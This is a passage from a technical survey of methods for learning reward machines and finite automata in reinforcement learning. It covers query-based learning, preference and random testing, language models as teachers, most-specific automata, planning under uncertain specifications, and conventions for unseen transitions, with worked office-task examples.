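Every other row of the full table repeats one of these four. The machine has four states instead of three because this form of L* attaches the reward to a state, not a transition, which splits Delivered into Paid and Finished. It otherwise matches the intended machine, and the teacher accepts it at the third equivalence query. L* has queried 24 sequences, not counting the empty sequence and the two counterexamples.

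Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so if the target has n states, the teacher rejects at most n − 1 machines. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n, the number of labels and the length of the counterexamples. With a perfect teacher, the final machine is right on every sequence. Unlike JIRP's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on very long episodes.

Such a teacher is hard to find, because anyone who could compare a proposed machine with the intended one on every sequence would almost have the intended machine already. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that equivalence queries are often impossible to answer in practice, and most work on reward machines replaces them with something weaker.

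### The agent or a demonstrator as teacher

Some of the researchers who developed JIRP later made the agent the teacher. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) have the agent answer both kinds of query by running episodes. A membership query checks whether the environment would give a given sequence of rewards for a given sequence of labels. To answer it, the algorithm builds a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the next label. The agent trains on this machine, with a separate table of value estimates, until it produces the label sequence or the environment's response contradicts the query.

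Some sequences are impossible or very hard to produce, so the agent stops trying after 500 episodes. The algorithm then records "no", and changes the answer if the sequence turns up later. Until then, a rewarded sequence that the agent couldn't reach counts as unrewarded, and the learned machine may give no reward for it. For an equivalence query, the agent trains on the proposed machine until a real reward contradicts it, much as in JIRP. The guarantee has the same limits as JIRP's, so using the agent as the teacher loses part of what L* offers.

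The experiments compared this active method with JIRP, another method for learning reward machines, and with a neural-network agent that received a history of its past states, using ten runs per task. On an office task that required visiting three marked places in the order a, b, a, c, the active method reached an optimal policy after about 0.2 million training steps, and on a repeating task after about 1.8 million. None of the other methods converged on either task within the training time. On the longest office task, the active method took about 4.0 million steps and JIRP about 4.5 million. In a Minecraft-like grid, the active method learned to make a hammer in 190,000 steps and a spear in 170,000, and the other methods again did not converge.

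These results support asking the teacher, though the size of the advantage varies. The paper's introduction describes the worst case as "88.8% faster", but taking 4.0 million steps instead of 4.5 million is a saving of about 11%. Xu and colleagues count training steps but do not report how many queries the learner made.

A demonstrator can answer the same kind of question. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function from demonstrations. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) first uses L* to learn the stages of the task. Each membership query is a sequence of subgoals. The demonstrator tries to carry it out, and the environment returns success or failure. If the sequence succeeds, the demonstrator demonstrates it several more times. If the sequence is impossible to carry out, the answer is "no".

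Memarian and colleagues replace the equivalence query with a test of a learned policy. They train a neural network to represent the reward, using the demonstrations and the automaton's state, and derive a policy from it. If the policy completes the task often enough, learning stops. Otherwise, simulated episodes supply a counterexample. This tests the policy and not the automaton, so an automaton with errors can pass if the policy doesn't encounter them.

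In the experiments, an agent flew a simulated vehicle over regions of four types. The hardest of the three tasks required visiting types 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in that order, and any other order meant permanent failure. One intermediate automaton accepted this order but also accepted 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. It was over-generalised because it let the agent recover from a mistake that should have ended the task. The method found the right automaton for all three tasks in at most three rounds. Memarian and colleagues do not report the number of queries.

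On ten new maps, the resulting policies completed the hardest task 96% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that remembered only which region types it had visited and 0.3% for one without memory. On the easiest task, the baseline with memory did almost as well as the policies, with a success rate of 93% against their 95%. The automaton helped most when the task repeated a subgoal, which a record of visited types cannot represent.

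### Comparisons in place of rewards

People often find it easier to compare two things than to assign a number to one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) therefore replaces the membership query with a preference query, in which the teacher says which of two sequences is better or that they are equally good. The paper's algorithm, REMAP, fills the observation table with unknowns. If the teacher judges two sequences equally good, REMAP gives them the same unknown. Otherwise it records which unknown is larger. It can then find the states by comparing rows, as L* does, and a constraint solver chooses rewards consistent with the recorded order.

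Preference comparisons determine the order of the rewards but not their size, so they cannot distinguish a machine that gives rewards of 0 and 1 from one that gives 0 and 5. REMAP learns the actual values from its equivalence queries, since each counterexample comes with its correct reward. If the target machine has n states and k possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries.

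Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 office and crafting tasks, with 100 runs of each. With exact equivalence queries, it always learned the correct machine. The number of comparisons followed the curve 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. L* would need N membership queries for the same table. The curve gives about 97 comparisons at N = 100 and about 1,460 at N = 1,000. Comparisons may be easier for a person than membership queries, but a large table needs more of them. In these experiments, a program with access to the true machine gave the answers instead of a person.

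The learner can also query an expert's policy instead of asking for the expert's opinion. Shehab and colleagues, whose method observes no rewards, choose pairs of routes that end in the same cell. If the expert's action probabilities differ after the two routes, the machine must be in different states. If the probabilities are the same, the pair rules nothing out. The algorithm samples the candidate machines that still fit and looks for pairs where half the sample predicts the same state and half predicts different states. It then queries the best 250 pairs, discards the candidates inconsistent with the results, and repeats the process with routes one step longer.

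In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid. Routes of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates, including 36 correct ones that differed only in how they named the states and labels. With 200 candidates in each sample, well-chosen pairs narrowed the set to these 36 by the time the routes were 13 steps long in 96.6% of 30 trials, using at most 1,750 queries at 250 pairs per step. Randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates at 13 steps. On a pick-up-and-deliver task, well-chosen pairs identified the machine by step 12 in all 15 trials, while random pairs had eliminated nothing useful even at 20 steps.

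Choosing the pairs also saved memory. An exhaustive search to depth 9 on the patrol task stored about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, while the active search stored about 292,000 at depth 13. But the method needs the expert's exact action probabilities after arbitrary histories. A person can't supply those directly, and Shehab and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with estimates from a limited number of recorded routes. The method also recovers only the machine's states, its transitions and the labelling function, so a separate step is still needed to infer the rewards.

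### Random tests instead of an equivalence query

If nobody can judge a whole machine, the teacher can draw random sequences and compare the machine's output on each with the correct output. A mismatch is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the machine. The remaining question is how many tests are enough to justify accepting it.

Fix a distribution D over sequences, and suppose that a machine is wrong with probability greater than ε on a sequence from D. The probability that m independent tests all miss the error is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Angluin's bound, which Hsiung and colleagues extend to machines with several reward values, gives the i-th proposed machine at least

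(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests. The probability of accepting it despite such an error is then at most δ/2ⁱ. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … adds up to δ, the learner ends with a machine whose error under D is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 369 tests for the first machine, 439 for the second and 508 for the third.

The result limits how often the machine is wrong on sequences drawn from D. But an agent trained on the machine searches for the sequences that get the most reward instead of drawing them from D, so a machine with a 1% error rate under D can still be wrong on the sequence the agent prefers.

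Suppose a learned machine for the full office is correct except that it also gives reward for the sequence mail, A, mail, B, office. Ignoring empty labels, there are eight possible events. In their experiments, Hsiung and colleagues drew the length of each test sequence from a geometric distribution and chose every label uniformly. Under such a distribution, the chance of drawing that sequence is at most 1 in 8⁵, or 1 in 32,768. A set of 369 tests will miss it about 99 times out of 100. The machine easily satisfies the bound, since its error under D is far below 0.01. But if this route is shorter than a real delivery, the agent will take it in every episode, and the machine will be wrong each time.

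A smaller ε would help, but setting it to 1/32,768 raises the number of tests for the first machine to about 121,000, and that number grows exponentially with sequence length. The teacher could instead test the machine on the behaviour of an agent trained on it, as Xu and Memarian do in their versions of the equivalence query. These tests focus on where exploitation is most likely, but they are weak evidence about the next policy, because the agent retrains after each correction and may settle on a different error. Another option is systematic conformance testing, which chooses sequences according to the structure of the machine.

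Random testing worked in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. As the number of tests per query rose, the learned machines became correct in almost every run, and agents trained on them earned almost as much reward as agents trained on the true machine. These were small gridworld tasks, though, where random sequences probably found most of the learned machines' errors quickly.

### Wrong answers and the cost of asking

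L* takes every answer as true, so one wrong answer can produce an under-generalised machine. In the coffee table, suppose the teacher wrongly says that the sequence coffee, coffee, office earns nothing. The row for "coffee, coffee" then matches the row for Start, and L* builds a machine in which a second coffee cancels the first. An accurate equivalence query would expose the mistake, but random tests might not. Hsiung and colleagues likewise assume that the teacher's preferences never conflict, and leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

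People may often make such mistakes because many of the queries are odd. Even in the tiny office, L* has to query the sequence coffee, office, office, coffee, office, office, coffee, office, and a designer may never have considered whether that should earn a reward. The number of queries also grows with the number of labels, since L* needs a row for every label after every state. The office has eight kinds of event, which allow 256 combinations, so a four-state machine would need 1,024 rows if all of them could occur. If each cell has at most one event, leaving out the impossible combinations reduces this to 36, but someone must know which ones are impossible.

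When an agent or a demonstrator acts out each query, nobody has to give an opinion, but the failing sequences have to be attempted too, as they are by the demonstrator in Memarian and colleagues' method. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot may have to break the decoration to find out that breaking it is forbidden. Only a teacher who can answer from knowledge avoids this.

A learner can reduce the number of questions by asking only about sequences that plausible automata classify differently. In candidate elimination, it finds two of the smallest automata that fit the examples so far, picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks about that sequence. The answer eliminates at least one of the two. Like JIRP, the method relies on a preference for small automata. It guarantees that the final automaton is as small as the examples allow, but not that it is correct.

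### Language models as teachers

A language model can answer thousands of membership queries. In the system that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built, the model answers them using a description of the task. They restricted its output to reasoning in words followed by "yes", "no" or "unsure". They added "unsure" because, when only "yes" and "no" were available, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then gave a definite answer. The learned automaton then contained features that neither the description nor the examples justified.

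Candidate elimination handles "unsure" answers well because the learner can query another sequence. L* needs a value for every entry in its table, so in the experiments it treated "unsure" as "no".

In the test task, a robot on an 8 by 8 grid had to reach a recharging tile, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it had been in water. The learner received two demonstrations and could put up to 32 questions per round to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed. A second algorithm used the demonstrations to conjecture further examples. For instance, a detour to a drying tile would be less surprising if the direct route was forbidden.

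Each candidate automaton's score combined its size with how improbable it made the demonstrations. Without questions to the language model, no run matched the true automaton's score before reaching the limit on rounds. Asking more questions generally improved the scores, and so did letting the model answer "unsure", especially with L*. Candidate elimination did at least as well as L* in every condition.

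The model's answers weren't enough. Even when the description contained all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of conjectures from the demonstrations to find a good automaton. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the drying rule from the description, candidate elimination performed almost as well, because the learner could infer the missing rule from the demonstrations. But a good score doesn't prove that an automaton is correct. Many runs found exactly the right one, while others ended with variants that were barely distinguishable from it given the demonstrations and this grid.

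A published transcript shows one way the answers can go wrong. When asked about a recharging tile followed by water, the model answered "yes" after checking only for the recharging tile, without applying the rule about water. Whether or not that answer was right, the same method would approve a sequence that satisfies the first rule but breaks another.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had also tried asking for a complete automaton, but got structures that seemed almost random. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) later had more success with this approach. In *ARM-FM*, a model writes the whole reward machine and the code that detects its events. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may check the result. Agents trained with these machines solved long, sparse-reward tasks on which the baselines made no progress, including three that involved finding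 keys and opening doors.

Those agents received the environment's reward as well as the machine's. To measure correctness more directly, Creus Castanyer and colleagues generated machines for 1,000 tasks and had another language model grade them. Larger models produced correct machines and code more reliably. However, a grader that reads the same description may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote the machine, so its grades are weaker evidence than a comparison with the true reward.

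More capable models should misread fewer descriptions, but they can't recover a rule that the designer forgot to write down unless common sense suggests it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that common sense can also mislead when the real rules are unusual. If the description doesn't settle whether a sequence should be rewarded, "unsure" is the correct answer, but the learner still has to decide.

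## The view that the learner should stay cautious about unseen sequences

When neither the traces nor a teacher can show whether a sequence should earn a reward, the learner can withhold the reward. The argument for this is that wrongly withholding a reward does less harm than wrongly giving one. In the first section, the agent only took a detour when the machine wrongly rejected mail, but it failed the whole task when the machine ignored decorations.

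Complete caution is useless, though, since a machine that pays only for the recorded traces carries nothing over to new ones. The learner has to generalise a little, and researchers have developed two main ways of limiting how much. One picks the most specific machine of a limited size, and the other keeps several candidate machines and plans with all of them in mind. (A simpler habit, which works one transition at a time, is to send any event that the learner has not seen in a state to a reject state.)

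### The most specific machine that fits

The first approach assumes the learner has only successful examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that failures can be unrealistic to collect, since for a self-driving car they might include hitting pedestrians. But as with ISA's goal traces, an automaton that accepts every sequence fits any set of successes.

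Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, added two restrictions. Given a set P of successful traces and a number n, the learner must find an automaton that meets both of these conditions:

- It accepts every trace in P and has at most n states.
- No other automaton that does this accepts a proper subset of the traces it accepts.

The first condition rules out memorising the record if n is small enough. If a more specific automaton fits, the second condition rules out the one that accepts everything.

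The office example shows how much the result depends on n. Suppose the only labels are coffee and office, and a trace counts as a success if it contains a delivery. The intended automaton then has three states and accepts any trace with an office visit at some point after a coffee. Say the record contains four successes: "coffee, office", "coffee, coffee, office", "coffee, office, coffee" and "coffee, office, office". The table lists some of the automata that meet both conditions for different values of n.

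| Most states allowed | Traces that a most specific automaton accepts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all traces | pays for doing nothing |
| 2 | those that contain a coffee | pays for coffee alone |
| 2 | those that contain an office | pays for an office visit alone |
| 3 | those with an office after a coffee | none |
| 3 | those that begin with coffee | pays for coffee alone, refuses "office, coffee, office" |
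| 4 | those that begin with coffee and later contain an office | refuses "office, coffee, office" |
| 6 or more | the four recorded traces | refuses every new trace |

Every row uses the same traces, so the size bound alone takes the learner from rewarding every sequence to rewarding no new ones. A designer who sets the bound to 3 has already given the learner a good deal of information about the task. Avellaneda and Petrenko acknowledge this, writing that the maximum number of states "determines the degree of approximation".

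Even the right bound doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the intended automaton. Two of the three-state automata in the table are equally specific, because neither accepts a subset of the sequences the other accepts. One is the intended automaton, while the other accepts some sequences it should reject and rejects some it should accept.

### How a solver finds one

Roy and colleagues start from the automaton that accepts everything and shrink it. At each step, they write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a more specific automaton exists, and pass it to a SAT solver. The formula has four parts:

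- The variables describe a valid automaton with at most n states.
- The new automaton accepts every trace in P.
- It accepts nothing that the current automaton rejects. To enforce this, the formula tracks every pair of states that the two automata can reach on the same trace. Whenever the current automaton is in a rejecting state, the new one must be too.
- It rejects something that the current automaton accepts. If such a trace exists, one of length at most n² does, so the formula only has to look for a short one.

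If the solver finds a solution, that solution becomes the current automaton and the search continues. If no solution exists, the current automaton is most specific. Like JIRP's search, this one must end because no automaton can recur.

In the office with n = 3, the solver might go from "all traces" to "traces that contain coffee" and then to the intended automaton. It might also go directly to "traces that begin with coffee" and stop there. Both outcomes satisfy the guarantee, and the traces don't favor either one.

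Avellaneda and Petrenko's older algorithm reaches the same goal by generating its own negative examples. When it finds that a candidate automaton isn't most specific, it adds a trace to the list of those the automaton must reject, and searches again. It adds these traces only to push the search towards smaller accepted sets, not because anyone observed them fail.

Roy and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 accepted traces from each. Their algorithm needed about a seventh as many steps on average, but each step was slower, and its average running time was 1.09 times that of the older algorithm. This comparison measured speed, not how often the learned automaton matched the original.

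A second experiment, which gives some evidence about correctness, inferred formulas in linear temporal logic, a language that describes sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Roy and colleagues took 12 common patterns, generated 10,000 traces from each, and searched for a most specific formula of limited size. With their faster method, the learned formula was at least as specific as the true one in five of the 12 cases. In the other seven, it over-generalised by allowing some trace that the true formula forbids, although the search was designed to avoid this. The program had a time limit and used a shortcut that gives up the guarantee, which may explain part of the result, but practical uses of the method will probably need similar shortcuts.

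### What more successes can settle

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can reliably identify finite automata from positive examples alone, however many it receives. Avellaneda and Petrenko note that a size bound removes this obstacle. There are only finitely many sets of traces that an automaton with at most n states could accept. If the record keeps growing until it includes every kind of valid trace, each automaton that rejects a valid trace eventually fails to fit the record. The remaining automata accept everything the intended one accepts, and the most specific of them is the intended one.

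In the office example, the successful trace "office, coffee, office" rules out the automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that begin with coffee. This removes the false reward for coffee alone without anyone observing a failure. But this works only if the intended automaton fits within the bound and the successes are varied. A demonstrator who always fetches coffee first never produces the trace that would correct the error.

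While the record is small, the learner could use a finer measure of caution. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2026) consider automata with at most n states, count how many traces of length up to 2n − 2 each accepts, and look for the lowest count. Any automaton with the lowest count is most specific, because two different automata of this size must disagree on some trace within that length. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether an automaton can achieve a given count is NP-complete. Their exact solver was much slower than Roy and colleagues' algorithm, although a quick search for a low-count starting point noticeably shortened the total time on three of ten hard samples.

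Choosing the automaton that accepts fewer traces settles some ties, but not always correctly. Of the 31 office traces with up to four labels, the intended automaton accepts 16 and the automaton that accepts every trace beginning with coffee accepts 15, so this rule gives the wrong answer.

### Keeping several candidates

The learner can also respond to the tie by keeping both three-state automata and giving reward only when both accept a trace. In this example, it then rewards traces that begin with coffee and later contain an office, so it never rewards a wrong sequence. A learner limited to one three-state automaton could not do this, because no automaton of that size accepts exactly that set of traces.

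Requiring agreement becomes impractical when there are many candidates, because one unusual candidate could rule out every plan. Most work on this approach therefore gives each candidate a probability. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) takes these probabilities from a Bayesian method that the three had published with P. Kamath in 2018. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each candidate and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations if that candidate is the true task.

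Suppose there are two candidate machines, "reach the office" and "coffee, then office", with prior probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7. Suppose also that the demonstrator picks a valid route at random, and that a quarter of all routes to the office include coffee. A demonstration that includes coffee is then four times as probable under the second candidate. One such demonstration changes the odds from 6:1 to 6:4 (probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4). A second changes them to 6:16, which makes the more specific candidate more likely. Bayesian inference thus also favours specific machines, but only as evidence for them accumulates.

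These calculations can be slow. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) estimate the probability of a task specification from demonstrations. The direct version of their method takes time exponential in the length of an episode, but they reduce this to polynomial time with binary decision diagrams, which store logical functions compactly.

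### A choice between two routes

Suppose the learner stops after one demonstration and assigns probability 0.6 to "reach the office" and 0.4 to "coffee, then office". An episode ends when the agent enters the office. The agent takes three steps before the rewarded step on the direct route, and seven on the route via the coffee machine. With γ = 0.9, the reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9³ on the first route and 0.9⁷ on the second.

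| Route | Worth if the office is enough | Worth if coffee is required | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.729 | 0 | 0.437 |
| Via the coffee machine | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

If the agent plans using only the more likely machine, it takes the direct route and has a 40% chance of earning nothing. If it averages over both machines, it fetches the coffee, because that route satisfies either one.

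The averaging agent chooses the coffee route by a narrow margin. If p is the probability that visiting the office is enough, and the coffee route is d steps longer, the detour is worthwhile when p < 0.9^d. For four extra steps, the threshold is 0.656. With a fifth, it would fall to 0.590, and the agent would go straight to the office.

### Four ways to satisfy uncertain instructions

Shah and colleagues consider four criteria for choosing a plan when the task is uncertain. A plan scores 1 on each candidate it satisfies and −1 on each one it doesn't.

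- **Most likely.** The agent considers only the candidate with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage.** The agent adds up the scores over all candidates and ignores their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret.** The agent weights each score by the candidate's probability before adding them up.
- **Chance-constrained.** The designer sets a tolerated risk δ. The agent keeps the most probable candidates until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drops the rest, and weights the scores as before.

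"Minimum regret" here means the lowest average regret, not the lowest worst-case regret. A plan's regret is the gap between what it earns and what the best plan for the true task would earn. In the office, the average regret is 0.191 for the direct route and 0.150 for the coffee route.

The agent goes straight to the office under the most-likely criterion and fetches coffee under maximum coverage and minimum regret. Under the chance-constrained criterion, its choice depends on δ. At 0.3, it must keep both candidates, so it fetches coffee. At 0.4, "reach the office" is enough on its own, so it goes straight there.

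The penalty of −1 also makes the agent more cautious than the averages in the table would. Before discounting, the direct route scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the coffee route scores 1. The agent now skips the coffee only if the probability that the office is enough exceeds about 0.83, compared with 0.656 under the averages. A designer can therefore make the agent more or less cautious by changing the size of the penalty.

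Maximum coverage can give very poor results when candidates conflict. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two candidates with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent from visiting a place, and a third with a probability of 0.8 requires it to. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two and fails the third, while minimum regret does the reverse. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the candidates come from different experts, and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations.

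To plan with any of these criteria, they run the automata for all the candidates side by side. Each state of the combined machine records how far each candidate has progressed, and the machine gives its reward once the outcome is settled for every candidate. The combined machine is also a reward machine, so the learning methods from the first section apply to it. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of candidates, but many of them are unreachable. In an example with two candidates, automata with four and three states have 12 combinations, but only five are reachable.

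### The dinner-table experiment

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot that sets a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the robot has to place them in order, but it can place the other five at any time. From 30 demonstrations, the Bayesian method produced 25 candidate specifications. The true specification was the fourth most likely, and the most likely one lacked an ordering rule.

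Each planner then ran 20,000 simulated episodes.

| Criterion | Candidates kept | States in the combined machine | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 |

On the physical robot, the planner with one candidate broke a rule in eight of 20 runs, while the other planners never broke one. This is strong evidence against relying on the single most likely machine, at least for this task. Most of the benefit came from the second and third candidates, and the other 22 made little difference. The drawback of keeping all 25 was that the planner used the fewest of the valid placement orders.

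The three-candidate planner did well even though the true specification ranked fourth and so was not among its candidates. Presumably at least one of the three contained the ordering rule that the most likely candidate lacked. The candidates therefore don't have to include the true specification, as long as each rule that matters appears in one of them with enough probability.

The same reasoning can also lead a robot to leave something undone. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper that builds on this method, describes a robot with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Given its uncertain instructions, the robot's best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

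### Rules that no candidate contains

A rule that appears in no candidate doesn't affect the plan. Suppose the seven-step coffee route crosses a decoration. Neither "reach the office" nor "coffee, then office" has a rule about decorations, so the agent still values the route at 0.478, although its true value is 0. The agent can't detect the omission from the candidates' probabilities, because they add up to 1 whatever the list leaves out.

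Adding a third candidate that requires coffee and forbids decorations may not be enough to make the agent avoid decorations. Let q be the probability of this candidate, and suppose that a coffee route that avoids decorations takes two steps longer and is worth 0.387. Without a penalty for failure, the agent switches to this route only if (1 − q) × 0.478 is less than 0.387, so q must exceed 0.19. Successful demonstrations may not make the candidate that probable, since a demonstrator can avoid decorations by accident.

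Demonstrations can also fail to distinguish between candidates that are on the list. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, prove that different task automata can produce identical observations in a given environment. For example, every route in the office that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues described passes a coffee machine, so more demonstrations there do not change the odds between the two candidates. Abate and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment.

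The proposed remedy is the opposite of caution. For each label, the learner guesses that it has no effect on the task and merges the states it connects. If the smaller automaton still classifies every observed sequence correctly, the learner drops the label. This would remove the coffee requirement, whereas a cautious learner might keep it. The observations don't determine which is right, so the choice depends on which error would do more harm if the agent later worked in an office with another door. In the two-route example, the agent loses 0.478 if the learner drops a real requirement and 0.251 if it keeps an unnecessary one.

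### The price of caution

If the office alone was enough, the cautious agent loses that 0.251 in every episode, about a third of what the direct route would earn. The coffee route earns the reward under both candidates, so an agent that always takes it never learns whether the coffee was necessary.

If the environment supplies the true reward, the agent would do better to try the direct route once. It loses 0.041 on average in that episode. With a probability of 0.6, it then learns that it can gain 0.251 in every later episode, which averages to a gain of 0.150 per episode. The trial is therefore worthwhile if even one more episode follows. This calculation assumes that a wrong guess only wastes a trip. If the untried sequence could break something, or if no true reward is available, the case for staying with the coffee route is much stronger.

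## What a learned machine does with an event it has not seen in that state

A learned machine in use must respond to every event sequence it meets, including unseen ones that the learner could leave undefined. If the agent carries coffee across the mail cell, the machine has to move to some state and output some reward, even if mail never occurred in the state Carrying in any trace. A completion convention is the rule that supplies these missing transitions and rewards.

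### How much of the table the traces fill

A machine's transition function is a table with a row for each state and a column for each label. With n events there are 2ⁿ labels, because each event can be true or false. The office has eight events, so it has 256 labels. Start and Carrying, the two states of the intended coffee machine where the task is unfinished, have 512 entries between them. Each label in a trace fills in at most one entry.

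Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that ISA needed an average of 8.7 traces to learn its coffee automaton, with an average length of 2.8 labels after compression. That makes about 24 labels in total, so the traces determine at most 24 of the 512 entries. Most of the 256 combinations can't occur in these offices, because decorations never share a cell with anything else and the office never shares one with A, B, C or D. The 25 labels that can occur still give 50 entries, and the traces leave at least half of them blank.

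Some blanks involve a label that the learner has seen in a different state. Others involve a new combination of familiar events, or an event that no trace contains.

### One delivery under different conventions

Suppose the office gets a rug. No trace contains a rug event in the state Carrying, but the learned machine is otherwise correct. The quickest delivery takes eight steps and crosses the rug, while a detour takes twelve. As before, the reward is worth 0.478 on the short route and 0.314 on the long one. The rug may be harmless, or the designer may want the agent to stay off it.

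There are several ways to fill in the blank:

- **Self-loop with zero reward.** The rug changes nothing. This assumes that an event is irrelevant until the data show otherwise.
- **Reject state.** The rug ends the task in failure. This assumes that anything outside the record is forbidden.
- **Unknown.** The machine gives neither a reward nor a refusal, and a person or another part of the system decides what to do.
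- **Solver's choice.** The program that searches for a machine can put anything in the entry, as long as the machine still fits the traces. This assumes nothing about the task.
- **Relearning on contact.** The machine uses a provisional entry, and the learner infers a new machine when the agent reaches the blank. This assumes that the environment still gives the true reward and that one contact does no lasting harm.

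The table follows the sequence coffee, rug, office under the first four. Relearning starts from one of these and then replaces it.

| Convention | Reward at the office | What the agent learns to do | Error if the rug is harmless | Error if the rug is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loop | 1 | crosses the rug | none | over-generalised |
| Reject state | 0 | takes the detour | under-generalised | none |
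| Unknown | undecided | depends on the decision | none yet | none yet |
| Solver's choice | 0 or 1 | depends on the entry | possibly either | possibly over-generalised |

The zero reward in the self-loop convention applies only to the step onto the rug. The agent keeps its progress and still collects the full reward at the office. To withhold that reward, the machine has to change state when the agent steps on the rug.

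The training program also has to convert an unknown verdict to a number before ordinary Q-learning can use it. If it converts the verdict to 0 and ends the episode, the agent learns to avoid the rug, just as it would with a reject state. L* similarly treated "unsure" as "no" in the language-model experiments.

The solver's choice is the least predictable. With four states and rewards of 0 or 1, there are eight ways to fill the entry for a rug in Carrying. Four of them give a reward for the rug itself, and of the other four, only the self-loop still gives a reward at the office. If a solver chose the rewards for ten blank entries at random, the chance that all ten would be 0 is 1 in 1,024, and an agent trained on the machine would search for any that were 1.

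### The default self-loop in ISA and Prob-IRM

ISA uses the self-loop convention. Its learner records only transitions between different states, each with a guard. At every step, the automaton follows a transition out of its current state if that transition's guard holds, and stays where it is if none holds.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues express this in answer set programming, a language of logical rules, with a rule that a state leads to itself if the program cannot derive that any outgoing transition holds. The self-loop therefore needs no evidence. The learner also looks for the smallest set of transition rules that fits the traces, so it adds a transition out of a state only if this helps to fit them. Since ISA gives a reward only for entering the accepting state, every self-loop has a reward of 0.

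The rule even covers events that appear in no trace, because the designer gives ISA the full list of events at the start. Suppose a rug is on that list and the agent enters a cell containing only a rug. If every guard requires at least one other event to be true, no guard holds and the automaton stays in its current state. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues excluded guards made only of negated events in their office experiments. If the cell contains both coffee and a rug, however, the guard "coffee" holds and the automaton changes state.

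Prob-IRM has the same rule, and also needs it because it calculates the probability of each machine state by summing over every possible label. A missing entry would leave part of the probability unassigned. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee, but only two of the 108 cells contain any. After one detection, the probability of coffee is only about 0.65. Prob-IRM moves that probability to Carrying and leaves about 0.35 in Start, because the labels without coffee satisfy no outgoing guard.

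### What LRM optimises

LRM, the method in *Learning Reward Machines* that uses the machine as a memory, handles transitions, rewards and unexpected labels separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if the current observation, the machine's state and the next action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. Testing this directly takes a lot of computation, so LRM measures how well the machine narrows down the next label, which is a weaker test.

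Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that followed label σ in the traces when the machine was in state u. LRM chooses the machine, up to a maximum number of states, that minimises

Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

where the sum runs over every step of every trace that has a next label. If three labels could follow, a uniform guess gives each a probability of 1/3, and the step costs log 3. If only one could follow, the step costs nothing.

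The cookie task from the first section shows why this produces a memory. Suppose the agent presses the button in four traces. In two of them, it goes through the hallway directly to the room with the cookie, once the blue room and once the green. In the other two, it finds one of these rooms empty, returns to the hallway, and then finds the cookie in the other room. Across the four traces, the agent is in the hallway at six steps.

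A machine with one state treats these steps the same. Four labels can follow the hallway (each room, with or without a cookie), so the total loss is 6 log 4, or about 8.3. A machine whose state records which room was empty predicts the next label exactly on the two return trips, which reduces the loss to 4 log 4, or about 5.5.

### Entries that LRM leaves to the solver

An entry that no trace reaches doesn't affect this cost, but two of the solvers that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested must still fill it. One uses integer linear programming and the other uses constraint programming. Both require exactly one next state for every combination of a machine state and a label that appears anywhere in the traces. If the machine can have ten states and no other constraint applies, each such entry can be filled in ten ways at the same cost.

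A third solver, local search, starts from a random machine. It changes one transition at a time and keeps the change only if it lowers the objective function. Changing an unreached transition does not affect the objective, so that transition keeps its current value, which may be the random one it started with.

Blank entries were common in the smallest tests. In the cookie environment, 1,000 random steps left an average of 59 labels after compression. By my count of its rooms and events, the environment can produce nine different labels, so a ten-state machine could need as many as 90 entries, one for each label in each state.

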